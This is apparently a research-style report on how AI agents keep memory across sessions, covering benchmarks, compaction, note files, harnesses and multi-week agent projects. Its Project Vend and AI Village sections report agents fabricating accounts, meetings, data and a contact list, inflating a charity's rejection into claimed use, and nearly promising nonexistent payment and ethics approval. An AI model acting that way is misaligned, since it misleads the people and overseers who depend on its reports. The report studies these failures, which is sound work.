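Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, introduced a broader test called MemoryAgentBench. A system receives long texts piece by piece, with an instruction to memorize each piece, and answers questions at the end. The benchmark tests four abilities: finding specific information, learning a new task from examples, understanding a long text as a whole, and replacing outdated facts.

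For the last of these, Hu and colleagues wrote lists of numbered facts in which later entries contradict earlier ones. They told the systems that higher numbers were newer and that the newest fact was correct. Some questions asked for one fact, such as the country where someone created a tool. Others required several, such as where a person's spouse had died, for which a system has to find the newest entry for the spouse and then the newest entry for that spouse's place of death.

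The table shows some of the results. The first column of scores is for a version of LongMemEval with histories of about 355,000 tokens. Every system except the first used GPT-4o mini. HippoRAG-v2 links stored facts in a network, and Zep, Mem0 and MemGPT are commercial memory systems.

| System | Recall from chats | Updated fact, direct | Updated facts, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, text in context | 63.3% | 78% | 28% |
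| GPT-4o mini, latest text in context | 30.7% | 45% | 5% |
| Keyword search | 45.3% | 48% | 3% |
| HippoRAG-v2 | 50.7% | 54% | 5% |
| Zep | 38.3% | 7% | 3% |
| Mem0 | 36.0% | 18% | 2% |
| MemGPT | 32.0% | 28% | 3% |

GPT-5 mini, a small model with a large context window, scored highest in all three columns but failed most questions that required several updated facts. Among the systems that used GPT-4o mini, plain keyword search scored higher on recall than all three commercial products.

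The comparison is somewhat unfair to Zep and Mem0. To save money, Hu and colleagues fed them text in pieces of 4,096 tokens, while other systems got pieces of 512 tokens on these tasks. They also found that smaller pieces usually improve recall. Still, the results justify wanting independent tests before trusting a vendor's own figures.

The questions about updated facts are also harder than most real updates. The old facts are true and the new ones are false, so a model has to ignore what it learned in training as well as the earlier entry. If a clinic changed its closing time, the model would only have to ignore the earlier entry. But length was clearly part of the problem. The reasoning model o4-mini correctly answered 80% of the questions that needed several facts when the list was 6,000 tokens long, but only 14% at 32,000 tokens.

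There is much less evidence on whether chat products decline to answer when they should. If the developer asks which payment company she chose and the model makes one up, she may build on a decision she never made. LongMemEval includes 30 questions that test this, but Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Coze before writing those questions.

### Using a memory to finish a project

A system could answer all these questions and still be unable to continue a project. To continue the clinic app, a model has to apply the March decision while it writes new code, even though nobody asks about it.

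MemoryArena tests this kind of use with 701 tasks, each made up of interdependent steps in separate sessions. In some, an agent buys six products that have to be compatible, so it might buy a television in one session and later need a stand that fits it. In others, it plans a trip for one traveller and then adds more travellers, who make requests such as having dinner with Rebecca on the second day. The remaining tasks involve web searches with a growing list of conditions, and proofs in mathematics and physics that build on earlier results.

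In one study, He and colleagues tested agents with three kinds of memory: keeping the full history in context, searching it, and using dedicated memory systems such as Mem0 and Letta. On average, the agents completed 9% to 20% of the tasks. An ordinary search that matched passages by meaning did best. The dedicated memory systems completed 12% to 14%.

In the shopping tasks, an agent could get most purchases right and still fail to complete the set. With the full history in context, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 79% of the individual purchases correctly but completed only 12% of the full sets. None of the agents completed any of the group trips.

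Poor memory doesn't explain all of these failures. Each stage of a group trip requires a plan with 30 slots and many constraints, which would be difficult even with perfect notes. Agents with the full history in context also did badly, so having the information available wasn't enough. He et al. found that agents sometimes failed to remember something and sometimes failed to use information that was already in their context.

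External memory helped most when the history was very long. In the web search tasks, GPT-5 mini completed 6% of the tasks with the full history and 28% with keyword search. In the shopping tasks, which produce shorter histories, none of the search methods or memory systems increased GPT-5 mini's share of correct purchases.

### Preferences or projects?

OpenAI designed ChatGPT's memory mainly to hold preferences and personal background. Its launch examples included a user who likes bullet points in meeting notes, a café owner, a parent whose toddler loves jellyfish, and a teacher who prefers 50-minute lessons. Even the examples for programmers were about the language and tools they liked. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* warns that ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail from past chats, and recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind.

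Anthropic focused Claude's memory more directly on work. The automatic memory covered project details, client needs and how a team did things, and Claude's search could recover the original discussion. In principle, this made Claude better suited to resuming a project, but the memory profile was still a summary, and no independent test compared Claude's memory with ChatGPT's on project work. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes a separate memory tool for developers building agents that work on long tasks.

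Both companies have since rebuilt their features. OpenAI began releasing a new system on 4 June 2026. iClarified's *OpenAI Launches Dreaming V3 Memory System for ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an attempt to fix outdated or wrong memories. The system extends "dreaming", OpenAI's name for the background process that had combined information from past chats since 2025. OpenAI admitted that the earlier process "was never sufficient as a standalone memory system", in a statement quoted by Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*.

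In OpenAI's tests, the new system raised factual recall by about 15 points, to 82.8%, and accuracy over time by about 23 points, to 75.1%. Adherence to preferences rose by 16 points, to 71.3%. If these figures are right, the system improved most at keeping information current, but it still got about a quarter of the answers in that test wrong.

As of October 2026, ChatGPT could use past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It looks for context only when this seems likely to improve a reply, and it may list the sources it used. *Memory in ChatGPT* also says that memory doesn't retain every detail. Some users preferred the old list of notes because they could control exactly what it contained. In the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user says they used the list as configuration instructions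 and finds the change very disruptive.

Claude now saves separate topics during a conversation instead of writing a summary afterward. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a deadline moves to September, and Claude accounts for the change in the user's next conversation without a reminder. Chats share this memory with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. As of November 2026, memory was on by default for individual users, including free users, but searching past chats required a paid plan.

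These changes make it more likely that a new chat in May would include the clinic's decision to use local time, but they don't guarantee that it would include the reason. For a decision that matters, the developer would still do better to write both down in a document and add it to each new chat.

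## How do agents use notes and summaries to continue work across sessions?

The harness, the program that runs an agent and decides what enters its context, can delete old material, replace it with a summary, save notes in files, give parts of the job to other agents, or search earlier contexts. Most long-running agents combine several of these methods, which differ mainly in what they lose and whether the agent can recover it.

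Take the agent that was trying to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. Early on, it learns from an error message that the payment company locks the shop's test account for an hour if two test payments arrive within a minute. It doesn't need this fact until 300 steps later, when it tests its repair. If it has lost the fact by then, it may lock the account and wrongly conclude that the repair doesn't work.

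### Clearing old tool results

Tool results can take up nearly all of an agent's context. Isabella He (2026) measured this in *Context engineering*, a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 read four invented review articles about ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long, and wrote a note comparing them. It did the same with four more, then wrote a synthesis. Its context ended at 335,279 tokens, of which 96.3% was the articles and 1.7% was the agent's own reasoning. With a 200,000-token window, the run would have stopped halfway. The articles were long on purpose, so tool results would take up a smaller share of the context for many real agents.

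Clearing removes old tool results and leaves the rest of the record alone. Anthropic's version starts when the context passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens. It replaces all but the three most recent tool results with short placeholders. The record of each call stays in place, so the model can still see that it opened a file and can open it again. Developers can change these numbers and exempt particular tools.

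Clearing is safest for results that the agent can fetch again. A file will usually still be there, but a web page may have changed, and the warning about test payments would reappear only if the agent repeated its mistake. Clearing also leaves the agent's own text in place. If the agent wrote down a wrong guess, such as that the payment page loads twice, the guess stays in the context after the test results that contradicted it are removed.

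### Compaction

Compaction shortens the whole record, including the agent's reasoning. It has three steps:

1. The context reaches a trigger. Anthropic's default is 150,000 tokens, and developers can set it as low as 50,000.
2. A model writes a summary of everything so far, including user messages, its own replies, tool calls and their results.
3. The software discards the old record, and the agent continues from the summary.

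When one coding agent compacts its context, it keeps the five files it opened most recently along with the summary, according to The Daily Compress' *Effective Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's advice to developers.

The developer can replace the default summary instructions, for example by telling the model to keep all decisions and unsolved problems. But nobody can predict everything the agent will need later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that this problem affects every method that permanently discards text.

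A summary can also make a guess look like a fact. For example, the agent's record may contain a suspicion about the payment page and three test results that count against it. If the summary keeps only the suspicion, later contexts will contain a plausible claim and no reason to doubt it.

### What survives twenty summaries

Each new summary condenses the previous summary and the newer text, so an old fact lasts only if every summary keeps it. If each summary keeps a given fact with probability r, independently of the others, the fact survives k summaries with probability r^k.

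| Kept at each handoff | After 5 handoffs | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

These values of r are hypothetical, but they show that an agent can write summaries that each seem excellent and still lose most old details over a long project. At the pace assumed earlier, a week of round-the-clock work uses about 20 million tokens. That means about 20 handoffs if the agent fills a million-token window each time, or about 130 if the software compacts at 150,000 tokens. For a fact to have a 90% chance of surviving the week, r would have to be about 99.5% in the first case and 99.92% in the second.

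The formula is too pessimistic about some facts, because they don't all have the same r. Suppose half of them, such as the goal of the project, survive every summary, and each of the others has a 90% chance of surviving each summary. The average is still 95% at the first handoff, but after 20 handoffs 56% of the facts remain instead of 36%. Those that remain are mostly facts that obviously belong in every summary. The limit on test payments is in the fragile half, since it has nothing to do with the work in between.

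### Files don't fade, but the agent has to open them

An agent can keep a fact from one session to the next by writing it to a file. Anthropic's memory tool gives a model a folder outside its context and commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete files there. The files are stored on the developer's own systems and remain after the session ends. The model decides what to write and when to read it.

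Text in a file doesn't change when the software compacts the context. Suppose an agent saves a fact with probability 0.95 and looks it up when needed with probability 0.9. Its chance of having the fact when needed is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, whether there have been three handoffs or 300. If the agent relies on repeated summaries instead, and each one keeps the fact with probability 0.95, the chance is also about 86% after three handoffs but almost zero after 300.

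The difficulty is therefore knowing when to look for the saved fact. By the time the agent tests its repair, nothing in its context may suggest that the payment company has a limit, so it has no reason to check. The vending agent had the same problem. It wrote long daily summaries but never retrieved them, so the information it had saved was of no use.

One remedy is to have the agent read its notes file at the start of every session, whether or not it expects to find anything useful. This works while the file is short. A file that collects every detail for weeks eventually takes up much of the context. The agent then needs an index or a search tool, and again has to know what to look for.

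Keeping the file short means the model again has to choose what to save. As Anthropic writes in introducing an article on agent memory, a model has to make this choice before it knows what comes next. In May 2026, Anthropic added a scheduled process that can revise these choices later. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) calls it "dreaming", the name OpenAI also uses for ChatGPT's background process. Anthropic's version reads an agent's past sessions and memory files, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganizes the files. Developers can let it change the files automatically or approve each change first. If three sessions had each locked the test account, the process might detect the pattern and save a rule about it, which none of the three could have done alone.

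### Searching earlier contexts

A harness can also save the entire record, so that the agent doesn't have to decide what to keep. Anthropic's Managed Agents service, which runs agents on the company's own servers, stores every event of a session in a log outside the model's context. The harness can then clear or compact the context without losing the original events. The agent can fetch any stretch of the log, for example to reread the events just before a certain action. If the harness crashes, Anthropic can start a new copy, which reads the log and continues from the last event.

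OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can keep notes across context windows instead of repeatedly compacting everything into one summary. It can also search earlier windows for a requirement or test result missing from its notes. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it made the change because each compaction can drop details, such as why a fix failed. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it Astra's default in Codex within weeks. The announcement includes no scores comparing Astra's performance with and without the feature.

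A full log preserves the limit on test payments, but as with chat memory, the agent may not think to search for it or may search for the wrong words. Notes can help. A note reading only "payment company is strict about tests, see first day" would be useless without the log, but it gives the agent a reason to search and a place to start.

### Giving part of the job to another agent

A lead agent can also keep material out of its context by handing a narrow task to a separate agent, or sub-agent. The sub-agent starts with only the instructions for its task in its context and returns only its conclusions. It may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, according to The Daily Compress. Ten sub-agents that each read 50,000 tokens would then add 10,000 to 20,000 tokens to the lead agent's context instead of 500,000.

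This arrangement also keeps the lead agent from seeing the sub-agents' failed attempts, so the lead agent can't copy them, as models tended to do when their own record was full of errors.

A sub-agent reports what the lead agent asked for. If the lead agent asked which file handles payments, the sub-agent will probably return a file name and leave out a warning it found about test payments. The lead agent also can't easily check a conclusion without seeing the evidence. Sub-agents are therefore better suited to questions with short answers, such as whether a program uses a certain library, than to work in which each step depends on details of the previous one.

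### Anthropic's harness for long software projects

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes how to combine files, a fixed routine and tests in software projects too large for one context window. It compares such a project to one staffed by engineers working in shifts, where each new engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift.

Two failures had kept agents from finishing these projects. In the first, an agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with the application half finished. The agent in the next session found code that didn't work and no explanation of it. In the second, an agent in a later session saw that much of the application worked and declared the whole project finished.

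The harness starts with a request such as "build a clone of Slack", the workplace chat program. The first session doesn't try to build the application. It prepares the project for later sessions by creating several things, which AI Engineer lists in its page on a 2026 conference talk:

- a list of features, each with a mark that shows whether it passes its test
- a set-up script that starts the application
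- a progress file for notes to later sessions
- a Git repository, which stores every saved version of the code

The feature list in Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* has more than 200 entries. An entry for the chat program might read: "A user can create a channel. Click the plus sign, type a name, press Enter, and check that the channel appears in the sidebar. Passes: no." Every feature is marked unfinished at the start, so a later session can check the list to see whether the project is complete instead of judging from a general impression.

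Each later session follows the same routine:

1. It reads the progress file and the saved history of the code.
2. It runs the set-up script.
3. It chooses one unfinished feature and builds it.
4. It tests the feature in a browser, by clicking and typing as a person would.
5. It marks the feature as passing, saves the code and updates the progress file.

Working on one feature at a time addresses the first failure by making a session much less likely to run out of context in the middle of a large task. If it still does, the next session can go back to the last saved version. The list of unfinished features addresses the second failure.

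The routine also means an agent doesn't have to know when to look something up, because every session starts by reading the notes. Reading them takes little context because most of the information about the project is in the code. A session that adds a search box doesn't need to know how an earlier one built the sidebar, as long as the sidebar works and the agent can read its code. Software is unusually well suited to this routine. In a negotiation or an investigation, much of what an agent learns doesn't end up in a product that a later session can inspect.

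Anthropic stored the feature list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite or damage it than a list in ordinary formatted text. The list could still contain errors. The browser tool couldn't easily detect some pop-up windows, according to a summary that shares the post's title, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*. An agent could therefore mark a feature as passing although a user would run into a fault, and the error would persist because later sessions would rely on that mark.

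ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* credits the harness with production-quality web applications. It describes engineering practice rather than a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how much each part of the harness contributed.

### Stopping work near the limit

Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached the end of its context window, a behavior sometimes called "context anxiety". The model could track how many tokens it had left, which Anthropic had advertised as an improvement, and this may be what let it react to the limit.

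The remedy was to add context resets to the harness. A reset ends the current context and starts a fresh one, so the model isn't working close to its limit. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer showed the habit when Anthropic ran it in the same harness, and Anthropic says the resets had become "dead weight". An unnecessary reset forces another handoff, in which the agent may lose information.

The episode is a reason for caution about any harness result. A method that compensates for one model's weakness may not help the next model, or may hinder it.

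### How much clearing and memory files helped in 2025

Anthropic released tool-result clearing and the memory tool on 29 September 2025, along with results from internal tests. On a set of complex search tasks, clearing alone improved agents' performance by 29% over a baseline with neither feature, and clearing plus the memory tool improved it by 39%. In a separate test with 100 turns of web search, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents complete work that would otherwise have failed when the context ran out.

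If the first two figures are relative gains, an agent that had succeeded on 50% of tasks would succeed on 64.5% with old text cleared and 69.5% with notes as well. Most of the improvement would then come from clearing, and the notes would add about five percentage points.

The announcement gives neither the number of tasks nor the baseline score, so it's hard to say more. Anthropic sells both features and chose the tests. Web search also suits clearing, since search results are bulky and an agent can usually repeat a search.

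### When to write the summary

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, tested whether compaction works better when the model chooses when to do it. Most harnesses compact at a fixed number of tokens, which may fall in the middle of a calculation. In their system, the software regularly prompts the model to decide whether to compact, based on a short list of conditions. The model should compact if it has settled a part of the problem, and wait if it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. It has to support its decision with quotes from its own record, and if it decides to compact, it also writes the summary.

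In one example, an agent had to identify a mushroom from four facts. When it compacted its context at fixed points, it lost facts it had already verified, then guessed "Morel Mushroom". When it compacted after settling each fact, it kept all four and correctly answered "Medusa mushroom".

The next table shows the percentage of correct answers for three open models, averaged over three sets of difficult search questions. The three methods in the middle columns acted when the context was 30% full.

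| Model | Full record | Delete everything | Keep the last three turns | Summarize | Model chooses when to summarize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6 | 38.2 | 41.2 | 41.5 | 46.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 63.9 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9 | 52.1 | 55.4 | 54.7 | 59.2 |

Letting the model choose when to summarize worked best, by about four to five points, but the model needed the list of conditions. Without the list, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 41.0%, no better than with summaries at a fixed point.

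In the middle columns, deleting the whole record and starting again from the question worked better than keeping it, and keeping only the last three turns worked about as well as a summary. So on these questions, much of the benefit of compaction came from removing old text rather than from what the summary preserved. This agrees with Xia and colleagues' finding that search agents gave up far less often when the software compacted their record early.

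Letting the model choose when to compact its record also cut the average cost per question by about half compared with keeping the full record. Because cached text is much cheaper than new text, Li and colleagues calculate that compaction saves money once the old record is more than ten times as long as its summary. In the search tasks, it was 20 to 80 times as long. The paper's abstract claims a much lower cost than summarizing at fixed points, but the results for the search tasks don't support that. Fixed summaries were cheaper for two of the three models and slightly more expensive for the third.

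Badly timed summaries reduced accuracy in mathematics. Li and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-4B, work on competition problems with 12 summaries at fixed intervals, and compared its answers before and after each summary. The answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. Some of these changes probably weren't caused by the summary, since a model that keeps working on a hard problem may change its answer anyway. But when the researchers skipped every summary at which the current answer was correct, accuracy rose from 41.4% to 52.9%. No real system could do this, because it would have to know the right answer, but the result shows how much timing can matter.

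The paper's largest reported gain, 18.1 points on one set of mathematics problems, is less impressive than it looks because the model used about 93,000 tokens per problem with self-chosen compaction and only about 16,000 without compaction. Compared with fixed summaries, which used a similar number of tokens, the gain was 7.4 points. All the tested models had open weights, and Li and colleagues note that leading commercial models may already be better at recognizing when their context has become a problem.

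### Can files replace a larger window?

The size of an agent's context window would hardly matter if its notes and summaries preserved everything it needed. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) tested this on tasks that last at least 12 hours, such as writing large programs, proving theorems and analysing scientific data. The agents work with ordinary files and can submit work to a separate program that scores it from 0 to 100 and returns feedback.

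One experiment tested whether agents benefit from carrying anything forward. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six separate two-hour attempts, with all files and history deleted in between. The continuous runs scored an average of 43.0, while the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1, so the agents did use what they had learned and didn't just improve by trying more often.

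The second experiment compared Opus 4.8 with a 200,000-token window and a 1-million-token window on 42 tasks. Both versions could save files, and the harness compacted their context when it filled up. The version with the larger window led by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after 12. On the full set of 134 tasks, Opus 4.8 improved by 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours, so the early lead was equivalent to nearly two hours of work.

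Files therefore didn't fully replace a larger context. The experiment can't separate two likely reasons. The agent with the smaller window had to hand over its work more often and could lose something each time. It also had less material in context between handoffs, so it had to know what to look up. The gap narrowed slightly, which is weak evidence against the first reason, since losses from repeated handoffs should widen it over time.

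These results seem to conflict with the search experiments, in which agents did better with a shorter record. Differences between the tasks may explain this. A search agent's old results are mostly of no further use, while an agent that has spent hours working on a program may need the details of an earlier test. Opus 4.8 is also a stronger model than those in Li and colleagues' study and may be less easily misled by old text.

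Even in the long tasks, most of the record was not worth keeping. In one 12-hour run, a GPT-5.5 agent reconstructed the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Only 27 of the 224 versions it submitted improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. Good notes for that run would have recorded those 27 improvements and, more briefly, which ideas had failed.

### One model, two scores

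The clearest sign of how much the harness can matter is from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The first score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. With this harness, the model keeps only the notes it chose to write between one request and the next. The second score comes from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its models. This harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

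The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. The table compares the harnesses at each level and gives the total cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, OpenAI's features | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
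| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At every level of reasoning effort, the second harness gave a much higher score at a lower cost. With the Standard harness, more effort generally helped, although the model did worse with low effort than with none. With the second harness, effort made almost no difference. A plausible explanation is that an agent with only its notes has to work out parts of the game again after each request, and more reasoning helps it do so.

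ARC Prize describes Astra's notes as unusually precise and dense, with a private shorthand for positions, rules and planned moves. One entry recorded the turn number and the player's coordinates, inventory and facing direction. The model still did far worse when it had to rely on such notes alone.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and the other harness to measure what a model can do with its developer's own tools. OpenAI put the 99.9% score in its announcement. In a footnote, OpenAI said that its harness changed two settings to better match real use and that the changes didn't specifically target this benchmark.

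Because both settings changed together, the scores don't show how much of the gain came from the preserved reasoning and how much from compaction. In the bottom row of the table, the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% at the "none" setting. If the model produces no hidden reasoning at that setting, there was none to preserve, which would suggest that the gain came mainly from retaining the conversation. A run that compacted the conversation but discarded the hidden reasoning would test this.

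## How have AI projects lasting days or weeks gone?

Since 2025, AI agents have run a shop, raised money for charity and written programs of hundreds of thousands of lines. These projects lasted from about a week to several months. All were too long to fit in a single context, so the agents depended on notes, files and databases. The software projects produced far more usable work than the others. Lost information did the most lasting damage where an agent's own notes were the main record.

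| Project | Length | Models | Record outside the context | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one: an office shop | About a month, spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Notes | Restocked the shop and acted as its wholesaler |
| Project Vend, phase two | Several months of 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Notes, customer database, stock records, reminders | Stocked shelves, approved purchases, stopped bad deals |
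| AI Village: a series of shared goals | Since April 2025, one to four weeks per goal | 19 models in 2025 | Each agent's notes, searchable chat history | Set the goals and occasionally steered |
| Cursor: a web browser | Close to a week | GPT-5.2 and others | Code | Designed the agents' roles and prompts |
| Cursor: a code migration | Over three weeks | GPT-5.2 and others | Code, automated checks | The same, with careful review still to come |
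| C compiler | Two weeks, published February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Code, tests, progress files | Built and improved the tests |
| Bun: a translation between programming languages | 11 days, 2026 | Claude Fable 5, before release | Code, tests | One engineer supervised about 50 workflows |

### A shop with a short memory

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the simulated vending business described earlier, let Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose products, set prices and answered customers on Slack. It had a tool for recording information such as cash balances, because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window.

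Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. The agent passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account it had made up.

Most of these mistakes had little to do with forgetting. The $100 offer, for example, was in the conversation. The most likely memory failure involved discounts. An employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, given that they made up 99% of the customers. The agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It may have forgotten the decision, or remembered it and given in to the next customer who asked. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made the model too ready to grant requests, but it also lists learning and memory among the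 experiment's substantial challenges.

The agent's notes could also be false. One afternoon it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened. A later session reading those notes would have had no way to tell that the meeting wasn't real.

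For the second phase, Anthropic put much more of the shop's information into records. A database tracked customers, suppliers and orders, and the stock list always showed what the agent had paid for each item. The agent could set itself reminders. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, a kind of procedure that Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) compares to institutional memory. Weekly losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

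Better records probably helped, but Anthropic also changed the model and the prompts, and the staff grew tired of haggling. A second agent, added as chief executive to impose discipline, approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

The remaining failures were mostly errors of judgement. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which US law has banned since 1958. The shopkeeper also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. Better recall would not have prevented either mistake, and people still had to step in.

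### Working from notes in the AI Village

The AI Village, run by the research group AI Digest, gives several agents their own computers, internet access, a group chat and a goal, such as raising money or organizing an event. In 2025 the agents pursued 16 goals, each taking 20 to 80 hours of running time, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* The agents worked only a few hours each weekday, so a goal that took several weeks could involve no more than a week or two of ordinary office hours.

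According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the software prompts an agent after every 40 actions to write down whatever it wants to keep, adds these notes to its existing ones, and starts a new session. When the notes become too long, the agent has to rewrite them more briefly. At the pace assumed earlier of one action a minute, a four-hour day would include six handoffs between sessions, and a four-week goal about 120. Most handoffs only add text, so old facts are mainly at risk when the agent rewrites its notes.

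Agents forget some facts. An agent may stop recording that it has a Twitter account and never post again. It can search the Village's history, but only if it realizes something is missing.

Other facts survive in a distorted form, which can do more harm:

- OpenAI's o3 filled gaps with plausible placeholder data, then forgot that the data was fake.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking while trying to list a product for sale, and recorded the errors in its notes as faults in the system. It then expected more faults, and spent most of two weeks unable to list the product.
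- Gemini 3.1 Pro noted some discussion threads to avoid because the agents there were only talking to each other. After it compressed its notes, this became a list of forbidden threads that threatened "context collapse", as Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, found by comparing the two versions.

Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that summaries often keep an agent's conclusions but omit its doubts. In one case, agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International sent them a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the rejection as evidence that the site was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling others that Heifer's teams used it to check more than 100 million people.

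Sharing a record among several agents didn't reliably correct such errors. When o3 claimed to have a list of 93 contacts for an event, the other agents believed it, and the group wasted more than eight hours on a list that didn't exist.

When a long project fails, it is often hard to tell whether the agents lost information or planned badly. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes a 2025 project in which agents had two weeks, or about 30 hours of running time, to design and run an experiment on people. They wanted to study how far people trust an AI's recommendations, and originally planned 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants, although they had no budget or premises. AI Digest's staff intervened because the agents were about to promise payment and ethics approval that didn't exist. The agents then recruited 39 people for a simpler survey but left out the experimental condition,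 so there was nothing to compare. Tekofsky thinks they lost track of the goal while cutting the plan down, but they may also never have understood which part of the plan was essential.

The Village's agents accomplished some of their goals in 2025. They raised about $2,000 for charity and held an event for 23 people, both with help from human viewers in the chat. After AI Digest closed the chat to viewers, the agents had much less help, but one still gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week. Newer models also did better with much the same memory system. Unlike o3, GPT-5.2 didn't abandon its goals to work on spreadsheets, and Claude Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits for a digital museum, compared with Claude Sonnet 3.7's eight.

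A second fundraiser in 2026 brought in only $510, even though the models were stronger. This result is weak evidence about memory, because most of the 2025 donations had come from viewers, who were less interested the second time. The 2026 agents promoted the campaign mainly to other AI agents.

In May 2026, AI Digest gave the agents a day to improve their own memory. According to an AI-written summary on AI Digest's page *Improve your memory!* (2026), several independently chose the same design, a short set of notes that pointed to a larger archive. Claude Opus 4.7 also reported sending duplicate feedback even though its notes included a rule to check whether it had already sent a message, a failure that a better archive wouldn't fix. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 responded with a script that blocks a message until the agent has filled in a short checklist.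 The page has no results on whether any of this helped with later goals. Kozobarich reports that the agents write many guides and lists of lessons but rarely go back to them.

### Software written by agents that start from nothing

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 agents had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. His article, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, reports that the project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. Even if all 16 agents ran around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours.

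Each session started with an empty context and the same prompt. The agent read the project's progress files, then claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. When an agent was stuck on a bug, it often kept a list of failed approaches for the next agent.

The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines, which would barely fit in a million-token window, if at all. It could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. But the programs it compiled ran slowly, and it relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Chris Lattner, who has created several compilers and programming languages, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026).

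Carlini didn't direct the agents' daily work, but he put a lot of effort into the tests. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. He then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only some files with the new compiler, so a failure pointed to particular files and each agent could work on a different bug.

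Missing information seems to have caused two of the project's problems. Agents often wrote functions that already existed elsewhere in the code, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes, but he still couldn't get the model to fix several of the compiler's limitations.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, ran even larger projects. At first, its agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. Some held on to tasks for too long, and 20 agents got through about as much work as two or three. They also avoided difficult problems. Cursor then had planners create tasks, workers complete one each, and a judge decide at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The results reported in Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* include a web browser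 of more than a million lines, written in close to a week, and a three-week migration of Cursor's own code that added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000.

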